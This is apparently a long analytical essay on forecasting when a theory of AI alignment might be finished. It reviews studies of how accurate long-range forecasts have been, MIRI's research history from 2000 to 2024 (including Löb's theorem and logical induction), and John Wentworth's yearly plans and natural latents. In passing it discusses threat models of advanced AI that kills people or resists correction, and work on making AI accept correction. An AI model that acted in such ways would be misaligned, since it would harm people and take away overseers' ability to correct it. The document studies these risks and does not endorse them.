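Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One, made in 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Whether that came true depends on whether Deep Blue counts or the machine must also hold a conversation. By contrast, a 1972 forecast gave a figure that can be checked. It put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Even exact forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000,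 but the two sources for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can judge their calibration. There is usually nothing to compare the forecasts with, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, so a high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful.

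Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener attached a rough probability to their forecasts in 1967, when they listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. A panel later rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). If "very likely" meant 80% and 45 of the 100 came true, the average Brier score would be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time.

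*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reaches a more favorable conclusion, rating the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about 2020 as "respectably high", though this assessment came two years before 2020. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy.

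Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated how long a technology would take as often as they underestimated it, which is some evidence against adding years to every forecast. They found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Muehlhauser found that all three studies had many of the same faults as the old forecasts, and he was not convinced by Fye and colleagues' use of random guessing as a baseline.

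### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best evidence on forecasts over decades comes from international politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to give probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last deadlines passed in 2022.

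Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes or secessions. Over 25 years, the event happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts on each subject with the other participants and with two mechanical rules. One rule always predicted no change, and the other gave every case the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known at the time.

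| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| True frequency for every case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to events that happened within that time and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster reasoned in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them, with exceptions in South Asia and North Korea. Specialists apparently shared this view, and it was right. Experts on borders forecast no better than non-experts.

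Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as placid. The samples were small, with only four nuclear experts in 1988. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer either 0% or 10% for unlikely events, so 65% of their answers were zero. Still, the new results are at least a modest exception to Tetlock's 2015 statement, quoted in Open Philanthropy's review, that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

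Many participants also raised their estimates too little for longer periods, including most of those who began at 10% or higher. An event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has about a 41% chance of happening within 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. By the same arithmetic, someone who gives a theory of alignment a 10% chance by 2031 should give it about 41% by 2051, unless they expect progress to become less likely.

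A question about nuclear war shows how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war broke out, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better). Human-level AI and a finished theory of alignment can each arrive only once, so forecasters who score well on either may just have been lucky.

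### Recent errors in both directions

Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its surveys was underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later found that actual progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. The two findings are compatible because the scenario described much faster progress than most experts expected.

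Forecasters' grades for their own work deserve some suspicion. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The AI Futures Project's grade is more believable because it reflects poorly on the project itself.

These forecasts were at most a few years old, so they are weak evidence about accuracy over decades. They are still a reason not to correct every AI forecast in the same direction. Someone who had learned from Dartmouth to double every time estimate would have made the median expert's recent error worse.

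### Forecasting a theory

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data, because psychologists had found that experts judge best when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AI forecasters can at least watch benchmark scores from month to month, but a theory of alignment has no such scores, and forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. By usual statistical standards, it takes about 40 independent yes-or-no forecasts to distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is guessing, and nobody will live to see that many of their own 25-year forecasts scored.

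The nuclear experts' skill was also largely in telling likely countries from unlikely ones. A forecaster with a single theory to predict has nothing to compare, and could show that kind of skill only by splitting the theory into many smaller problems and giving each its own probability. Each problem would also need its own test and deadline. The Dartmouth proposal had its parts well worked out but didn't set these for each of them.

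Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only money and hard work, from insight, for which their example is the Riemann hypothesis. People can often predict fairly well how long grind will take, but predictions about insight need much wider margins of error. Forecasts about an alignment theory should have even wider margins, because the problem hasn't been stated as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis.

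Someone also has to decide whether the theory is finished. Even Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear question, which could be judged by a test explosion, had a doubtful case, because India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power. They rescored the five-year forecasts as if India had declared itself between 1988 and 1993, and the average scores for experts and non-experts did not change. A forecast about one theory has no other cases to average with, so a different reading of "finished" could turn a success into a failure.

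Open Philanthropy's review describes a partial remedy, naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus did this when it asked whether two companies would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices worked. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists would settle it by majority vote. For alignment, one could name researchers from rival camps and ask whether most of them will accept some theory by 2045. The forecaster would then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the mathematics, and allow for some judges being unable or unwilling to give a verdict.

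## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt, 2000 to 2024

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they gave its mission in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute took the name MIRI in 2013. No other organisation has worked on formalising Friendly AI for as long, but its researchers gave hardly any dates for finishing the theory. Most of the dates they did give come from the institute's first two years and are for building a superhuman AI.

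### Dates for a machine

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for creating an intelligence greater than any human's, though he preferred 2005. He called 2010 a probable deadline, not the most likely date. He feared that nanotechnology would soon be able to destroy humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first. He planned to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would redesign itself until it overtook people. The plan allowed no time for working out what the AI should want, because the AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next.

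Over the next year he moved his expected date earlier, to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, an email to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he no longer imagined the whole human race pooling its computers for the task, and that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where she could find the development plan, the funding and the staff.

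A year after that, another member reminded him of an earlier range of 2008 to 2025. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that his range was now 2005 to 2020, and more likely 2008 to 2015. Both ranges have passed, and he gave no probabilities for them. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That request does not cover the 2002 range, which he gave three weeks after the cutoff.

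In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky came closest to estimating how much work safety would take. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because by comparison "there isn't that much to be done". At that ratio, friendliness would take less than a year of a ten-year project with a constant staff.

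That estimate covers putting a friendly design into code and teaching it values. Yudkowsky thought that inventing the theory might take great depth of understanding, but he did not say how long it would take. He said that faster computers would make AI easier to build but would not make the theory easier to invent, so waiting would not help.

At this stage he also did not think anyone had to define "good" in advance. He thought the hard part was designing an AI that wanted to learn what is good. In principle, programmers might then supply the rest by answering its questions about hypothetical cases, without any formal theory of ethics. He doubted this would happen in practice, because he thought anyone able to design such an AI would already have strong ideas about its values.

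### From code to theory

In late 2002 Yudkowsky decided that his 1997 AI proposals would have been fatal if anyone had carried them out. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls concluding that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He wanted to complete his map of Friendly AI, and to build nothing until he knew that it was safe. He found that AI researchers gave little credit for this and respected people who had code, or who would have it as soon as someone funded them.

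His account gives no date for completing the map. As he came to think the problem was harder, he stopped publishing dates for solving it. This may have been honest, but it left outsiders with no forecast to check while the institute was working on the theory.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to build that AI. He also thought that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another reader answered that there is no point in being first unless the plan leads to a good outcome. A third hoped that someone might combine one team's theory with another team's AI.

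In 2012 critics were still objecting that a perfect theory would arrive after others had built AI. So far they have been right about the order, since companies have built very capable systems and nobody has a complete theory of friendliness. Whether a capable AI is safe without such a theory is a separate question. Yudkowsky partly agreed with the critics. In 2013 he argued that Friendly AI needs more research steps that must be done in sequence than ordinary AI does, and concluded that ordinary AI should slow down.

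The institute moved most of its effort into mathematics in 2013. That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the change with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two of GiveWell's informal advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records Yudkowsky's plan to bring together people who could chart all the theoretical problems "between here and there" and to find the money to pay them. His next step would be to write up a list of open problems as fast as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

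He mentioned two time spans in explaining this plan, but neither was a forecast for the theory. He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project "30 years from now" with results that would make its nearly finished system safe. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. He also described an AI that tries out policies in simulation and keeps whichever has worked best. If such policies also controlled how the AI modified itself, he said, perhaps "an additional 50 years of research" would show how to get something useful out of it.

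If Yudkowsky was right that safety has to come first, the theory must be ready when someone starts designing the AI, which may be years before the AI works. Steinhardt disagreed. He described a sliding scale in which more technical work on safety lets developers add it later in a project, while building it in from the start needs the least technical work but far more persuasion. Amodei asked why a vision system that nobody fully understood should make a larger AI dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would happily put an ordinary statistical vision system inside a Friendly AI. He worried about the parts that set policy or rewrite the AI's code, because an error there could permanently change its purpose.

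### The 2014 agenda

In December 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published MIRI's technical research agenda. Its central part, on what they called "highly reliable agent design", covered four topics:

- How a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine itself. Solomonoff's rule cannot do this.
- How it should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are copies of it, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two programs.
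- How it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or disprove.
- How it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose decisions it cannot work out in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein also discussed how a machine might learn human values and how to make it accept correction. They did not give a date for solving any of these problems. MIRI's plans from these years covered tasks for the coming months, such as running workshops, hiring researchers and writing up open problems. Someone could check whether MIRI had completed these tasks, but could not judge whether the theory was on time because MIRI had set no schedule for finishing it.

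### Why an agent that needs proofs cannot trust its successor

Suppose an AI runs a power station, and its goal, G, is that the reactor never overheats. It takes an action only after proving, from a system of axioms T, that the action leads to G. It now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI cannot approve this successor, even though it looks as safe as a successor could be.

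The AI does not know what the successor will do, since the purpose of building it is that it will think of things the AI can't. The AI therefore has to reason in general terms about any action b:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves "b leads to G".
2. If T proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.
3. So anything the successor does leads to G.

The AI can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is harder to prove, although it seems more obvious because it only states that T's proofs are reliable. T itself has to prove it, and Löb's theorem, which made two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, makes that difficult. By this theorem, if T proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S.

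The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Adding "S is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that proves T has no proof of S. If the larger system contained a contradiction, T alone could prove S by assuming that S is false and deriving that contradiction. So by proving that T has no proof of S, the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must therefore be inconsistent, so T proves S.

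Now let S be "b leads to G". The AI can prove line 2 for an action b only if it can already prove that b leads to G. To prove that, it would have to check every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. And if T could prove line 2 for every statement, T would prove every statement, including false ones.

An AI can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T be a set of axioms, let T₁ be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation has to give up an assumption. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, and the last of them can't approve another. An AI that rewrites itself 10,000 times would have to start with T₁₀,₀₀₀, and each rewrite would take away some of its ability to reason.

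Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 paper, along with several partial ways around it. One was an endless chain of systems in which each trusts the next, but constructing it required technical devices that they did not consider a good model of how an AI should reason. Paul Christiano and others developed another idea, which came out of a workshop in November 2012. A system that assigns probabilities to its beliefs can describe those beliefs without contradiction if it is allowed to be wrong about its own probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof shows that such a set of beliefs exists, but no program can compute it.

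The obstacle rules out one very strict design but does not show that Friendly AI is impossible. People trust their own future reasoning without proving that it is sound, and a machine could do the same. But the strict design was the one meant to provide the reliability of a proof over thousands of rewrites. Without it, researchers need another argument for why a small chance of error at each rewrite would not add up.

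### Logical induction

MIRI made its clearest advance on the third topic, assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Kolmogorov's axioms require every statement that follows logically from what is already certain to have probability 1. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore be certain of every theorem immediately, however long its proof, which nobody can do. For example, the sensible probability that a digit of π no one has computed is a 7 is 10%, but the axioms require it to be 0 or 1.

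In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed a standard for such answers, based on a betting market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement it is considering, and this price is the probability it gives the statement. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow program keeps publishing proofs, which gradually reveal which shares pay out.

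The traders in this market are programs. Any program can be a trader if the time it takes to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the day. The value of a trader's holdings on a given day depends on which unsettled statements turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all days and all combinations of truth and falsehood that the proofs published by each day have not ruled out. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

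This one condition forces the prices to make sense in many ways. For example, if the reasoner priced both "S" and "not S" at 0.6 every day, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of 1.2 and pay out exactly 1, whichever was true. The trader would make 0.2 a day without risk, so a reasoner that meets the criterion can't keep setting such prices.

By the same argument, the reasoner must recognise patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a fast program can list a new theorem every day, each taking far longer to prove than to write down. If the reasoner kept pricing new theorems at 0.8, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect 1 and buy another. The trader would never risk more than 0.8 at a time, and its winnings would have no limit. The reasoner must therefore learn to price each theorem close to 1 on the day it appears. If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant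 digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle at 0.1.

Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a program can meet the criterion. Each day, the program adds one more trader from a list of all possible traders and gives it a budget that limits its losses. It combines the traders' trades into those of a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the trades change smoothly as the prices change. If the combined trader would buy at a given price, the program can raise the price until the trader stops buying or the price reaches 1.

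The criterion concerns only what happens in the long run, though. A reasoner that meets it would still meet it if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense. The program is also far too slow to use, and the proof gives no useful estimate of how soon its prices become any good.

Logical induction also does not tell an agent what to do. To choose between actions, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. Once market prices rule out an action, the criterion puts no useful limits on predictions of its consequences, because no trader can win a bet on the consequences of something that never happens. A reasoner that meets the criterion does learn to trust its own later prices. Roughly, if it learns that tomorrow's price for a claim will be at least 0.9, today's price will be about that high too. This is a weaker form of the trust that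 Löb's theorem rules out, and it too holds only in the long run. It concerns beliefs, so it does not guarantee that a successor will pursue the right goal.

The time this took depends on the starting date, as it does for the older fields. The logical induction paper came 21 months after MIRI's agenda and 52 years after 1964, when the logician Haim Gaifman published an early account of probabilities for logical statements.

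### What outsiders thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research before deciding to grant it $500,000. It asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to read five papers on highly reliable agent design, and it consulted its own technical advisers. They thought this work had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research, though Open Philanthropy called that conclusion particularly tentative. It compared the output it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

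The review came out at about the same time as the logical induction paper and did not cover it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million in 2017, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed the paper very positively. A single result can evidently change an assessment of a small theoretical programme a great deal.

Also in 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. The argument he found most convincing was that advanced AI may leave no chance to correct mistakes, that people who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a small one could be catastrophic.

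Dewey agreed that Solomonoff's rule and similar theories were unsatisfactory, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave. But he gave highly reliable agent design only about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build the first advanced AI systems safely, if it became a mature field and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to account for the other research he expected people to do.

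His main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system. He thought that if such theories were going to help with advanced AI, some should already have helped with existing AI, especially if the two turned out to be similar. He also expected good basic science to win over more AI researchers than MIRI had. He thought they might be ignoring MIRI because it worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed this had happened in philosophy, where the few philosophers he knew to have studied MIRI's decision theory closely thought well of it. But the reviewers of the AI papers had understood them and were still mostly unimpressed.

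Dewey put more hope in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. This resembles the method Yudkowsky had thought possible in principle in 2001, in which programmers answer the AI's questions. Dewey argued that such an AI would not need a perfect model of what people want, because even a vague one would let it work out that they don't want to be killed, and it could ask about the rest. He also expected at least some serious problems to show up in earlier, weaker systems, though he was fairly sure that others would not. The failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model in 2026 fit the first of these expectations, but the second has yet to be tested.

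Soares replied that he did not expect an advanced AI to need bug-free or proven code. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, but could also leave it misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He feared that they would then be unable to find a fix in a reasonable time. He compared early design mistakes to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That small choice was still causing security holes decades later.

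Soares was now defending theory as a way to avoid confusion, whereas MIRI had said in 2013 that a design nobody had proved correct definitely would not work. He thought AI was the kind of subject that has a basic theory, and he thought this because the work of Bayes and Pearl had been useful in it. His hope is reasonable but harder to test than a promise of proofs, since almost any result might reduce somebody's confusion.

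Dewey's 10% is one of the few numbers anyone attached to MIRI's programme. It is the chance that the theory would help if it matured, and he did not estimate the chance that it would mature in time. Someone who accepted his figure and thought the theory had an even chance of maturing in time would give it a 5% chance of helping.

### MIRI's own verdicts

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had been working on new lines of research since 2017, alongside its older theory. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to the neural networks that other developers were training, a basis for AI that people could understand and direct from the beginning. He described the general aim as "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave no date for success. MIRI would also keep most new results private by default, partly because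 they might help others build dangerous AI sooner, so outsiders could no longer judge its progress.

In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main effort. A lack of money does not explain the decision, because earlier that year Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to the institute up to then.

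In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. He wrote that he was not asking for provable alignment, and would accept an AI that could do something decisive if the chance of it killing a billion people was less than 50%. He also wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He meant this as an illustration rather than a forecast, but it is the closest he came after 2002 to saying how long the theory might take. It suggests that he thought the missing ideas were simple but very far off.

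On 5 January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, set out a new strategy that put policy first, communication with the public second, and research third. MIRI's leaders now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time unless governments stopped the race to build AI smarter than people. They wanted an international agreement to halt that work. MIRI started a team to study how such an agreement could work, and later in 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team.

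MIRI changed its strategy because its leaders had decided that AI would almost certainly arrive before the theory did, though they did not claim that the theory was impossible. They had in effect accepted Legg's forecast, but where Legg had worried that a cautious team would lose the race, MIRI now wanted to stop the race.

### Where the theorists went

Yudkowsky and Soares turned to the general public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025 that argues for an international ban on building superhuman AI.

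Other researchers carried on with the mathematics. Abram Demski returned to the question of when an agent can trust its successors. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, published a theory of how a mind might organise information into concepts. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had supported for years, set up a small group called CORAL to develop a theory of agents based on the mathematics of learning.

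Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the logical induction paper with four others, later started a project on human reproductive genetics, hoping that a later generation of more intelligent people would have a better chance of solving alignment. He presumably expects the theory to take decades, because those children would have to grow up first.

Some technical work also continued inside MIRI. In 2024 Max Harms proposed that an AI should have only one goal, to remain open to correction by people, and he tried to define this mathematically. In November 2025 he published serious flaws he had found in his definition. By 2026 none of these researchers had a formal account of friendly AI that specialists generally accepted.

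### A hard problem or a wrong approach

MIRI's record is some evidence that the problem is as hard as the institute feared. Its older theory gave only partial results, its attempt to find a new basis for AI failed, and nobody outside MIRI has produced a complete theory either. But the same small group chose both approaches, and MIRI never had more than a few dozen employees. Two failures by people with similar tastes are much weaker evidence than two failures by groups that disagreed with each other. The lack of a complete theory from outsiders is also little evidence of how hard it is to find, because few of them were looking for one.

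The case that the approach was wrong rests on how AI developed. Dewey doubted that the first advanced systems would be understandable in MIRI's terms, especially if they came soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody designs them from axioms about reasoning. Logical induction has had little visible influence on how companies build or test these systems in the ten years since it appeared. If the theory were right but incomplete, it would probably have been of some use by now.

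MIRI's supporters reply that they never expected the easiest way of building AI to be safe. In 2013 Muehlhauser already thought the fastest route would be a jumble of machine learning and other methods. The success of neural networks shows that people can build capable AI without a theory, but not that they can control AI more capable than themselves. Leike, who is much more optimistic, also calls that problem unsolved.

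On balance, the evidence suggests that MIRI chose a poor way to help with the AI that people actually built, but it shows little about how hard the theory would be for a larger and more varied group to find. If the problem is simply hard, forecasters can count MIRI's years as time spent on it without success, like the years for which a conjecture stays open, but if the approach was wrong, most of those years are no help in estimating how long a better approach would take.

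The four central topics of the 2014 agenda allow a rough estimate for the first case. If logical induction settled one of them after 21 months and the other three were still open at the end of 2024, ten years after the agenda, there was one success in about 32 topic-years, a rate of about 3% a year. If each remaining topic has that rate and they are independent, the median wait for the last of the three is about 50 years, or until the mid-2070s. But a rate based on one success is very uncertain, and a standard 90% confidence interval for it gives median waits from about 10 years to nearly 1,000.

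Even this range leaves out the work of saying what the machine's goal should be, which is not among the four topics.

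## John Wentworth's yearly plans, 2021 to 2025

MIRI's researchers rarely said how long their theory would take. Around the end of each year since 2021, John Wentworth, who works on many of the same questions outside the institute, has published a plan for solving alignment. He gave odds and dates in the earliest plan and described how the work was going in the later ones, so the plans show how his forecast changed as evidence came in.

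### Reading an AI's concepts and changing its goal

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) argued that people were too confused about agents, meaning things that pursue goals, to know which experiments would help with alignment. He argued that incremental improvements to existing methods would not solve the problem. He thought MIRI's question, how to build an AI with provable guarantees, was too narrow. He expected a theory of agents in general, including bacteria and markets, to be easier to find because there are many existing agents to check it against.

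Wentworth gave the fullest account of his approach in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Researchers would first learn to read the concepts inside an AI, using a method that would keep working on new kinds of AI. They would then look through those concepts for a good goal and edit the AI so that its search for plans aimed at that goal. In 2021 he wanted the goal to be human values. By the end of 2022 he was also considering more modest goals, such as accepting correction from people, and thought the choice should depend on which goals the AI turned out to have concepts for.

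Researchers can already change what a neural network "knows" by finding a small part of it that seems to represent a concept and editing that part. The methods are unreliable, and the part often turns out to represent several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this is because researchers assume what sort of part represents a concept, such as a single neuron, instead of finding out. To find out, they need to know which features of the world a mind is likely to have concepts for. He expects very different minds that learn in the same environment to end up with mostly the same concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

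He also wants definitions that still work when someone searches hard for a way around them. His example is an engineer who wants the radio signal from a device to reveal nothing about the data inside. Zero correlation between the signal and the data isn't enough. If the data is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 reveals that the data is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, is zero only if the signal reveals nothing about the data. Wentworth would like a definition of "tree" or "human" that is as hard to get around as this one.

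### Natural latents

His main mathematical result so far is joint work with David Lorell. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when one mind can be sure that its latent variables will translate into those of another mind, whatever the other mind's latent variables are. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin.

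Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both minds can observe. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small number. Someone who sees either part alone can work out Λ almost exactly.

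The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Anyone can estimate it from one region of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the molecules in a distant region from the molecules in that one.

A simplified version of one of their coin examples illustrates the conditions. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice draws a coin at random and tosses it in two batches of nine. Let X₁ and X₂ be the batches, and let Λ be which coin she drew. If she doesn't know which coin it is, mostly heads in one batch leads her to expect mostly heads in the other. If she knows the coin, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because guessing the coin from the majority of nine tosses is wrong only about once in 1,100 times. After one batch, the remaining uncertainty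 about the coin averages about 0.005 bits, compared with 1 bit before any tosses. With one toss in each batch, it would average 0.47 bits, and the choice of coin would be a poor natural latent.

Now suppose Bob predicts the tosses exactly as Alice does but uses a different latent variable, perhaps how the metal is distributed inside the coin. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable also makes the two batches independent, it must determine, almost exactly, which coin Alice drew. To see why, imagine Bob knew his variable but was still unsure of the coin. He could then learn which coin it was from the first batch, and that would help him predict the second. But given his variable, the first batch can't help him predict the second, so he can't have been unsure.

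They also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might have no concept of a coin and use the first batch itself as his latent variable. This is allowed because someone who already knows the first batch learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. To guarantee a translation even then, Alice needs a concept that can be recovered from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have used the second batch, so her concept must be recoverable from that one too. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this guarantee is close to the one Wentworth's plan needs.

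The tolerance ε matters because the coin has no exact natural latent. Any result in the first batch can occur with any result in the second, so nothing informative can be worked out with certainty from each batch separately. Wentworth's earlier versions of the theory required infinite systems and did not handle approximation well, which made them hard to apply to real objects. In the new version, small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation.

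Wentworth also argued in 2023 that an approximate goal is safe to give a powerful AI if the approximation is good everywhere. Suppose an AI's score for every plan is within 1 point of the plan's true value. The AI can overrate the plan it chooses by at most 1 point and underrate the best plan by at most 1 point, so the chosen plan is at most 2 points worse than the best. Problems arise when the score is badly wrong for some plans. In his example, when Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of useless tiny ones. When they judged it by weight, it produced useless lumps of metal.

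The theorem is not enough to support this argument. Its ε is an average over the situations that Alice and Bob expect, so it can be small even if the error is large in rare situations, which are the ones a powerful search may find. The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the parts they observe, but an AI far more capable than people would often predict better.

Wentworth has a partial answer, based on the limits of prediction. In a gas, every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules, so even a superintelligence soon can't predict anything about their motion beyond what follows from the energy, the number of particles and the volume. People and machines should therefore have the same concepts for gases. It is much less clear that anything similar makes them share a concept of kindness.

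### How the forecasts changed

In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. His gut estimate for the median arrival of human-level AI was 2031 to 2036, 10 to 15 years away. A year later he said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three to settle the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. He had kept his public odds lower to allow for unpleasant surprises.

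| End of year | Time left before human-level or self-improving AI | Chance of success in time | Next milestone | Previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10–15 years | Better than 50% | Efficient algorithms that find abstractions, by mid-2022 | None set |
| 2022 | 9–14 years | Slightly higher than in 2021 | Algorithms based on his newer mathematics | Missed |
| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Success with an image generator, then a simple product | Not reported; natural latents took over |
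| 2024 | About 10 years, or 2–3 | Below 50% | Another project with an image generator | Failed |
| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | The next core piece of the theory | Not reported |

Wentworth hoped to have algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but in December he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that switch on and off, with little success. A smaller test on a network that generated handwritten digits went well. He had also spent much of the year attending conferences and training other people.

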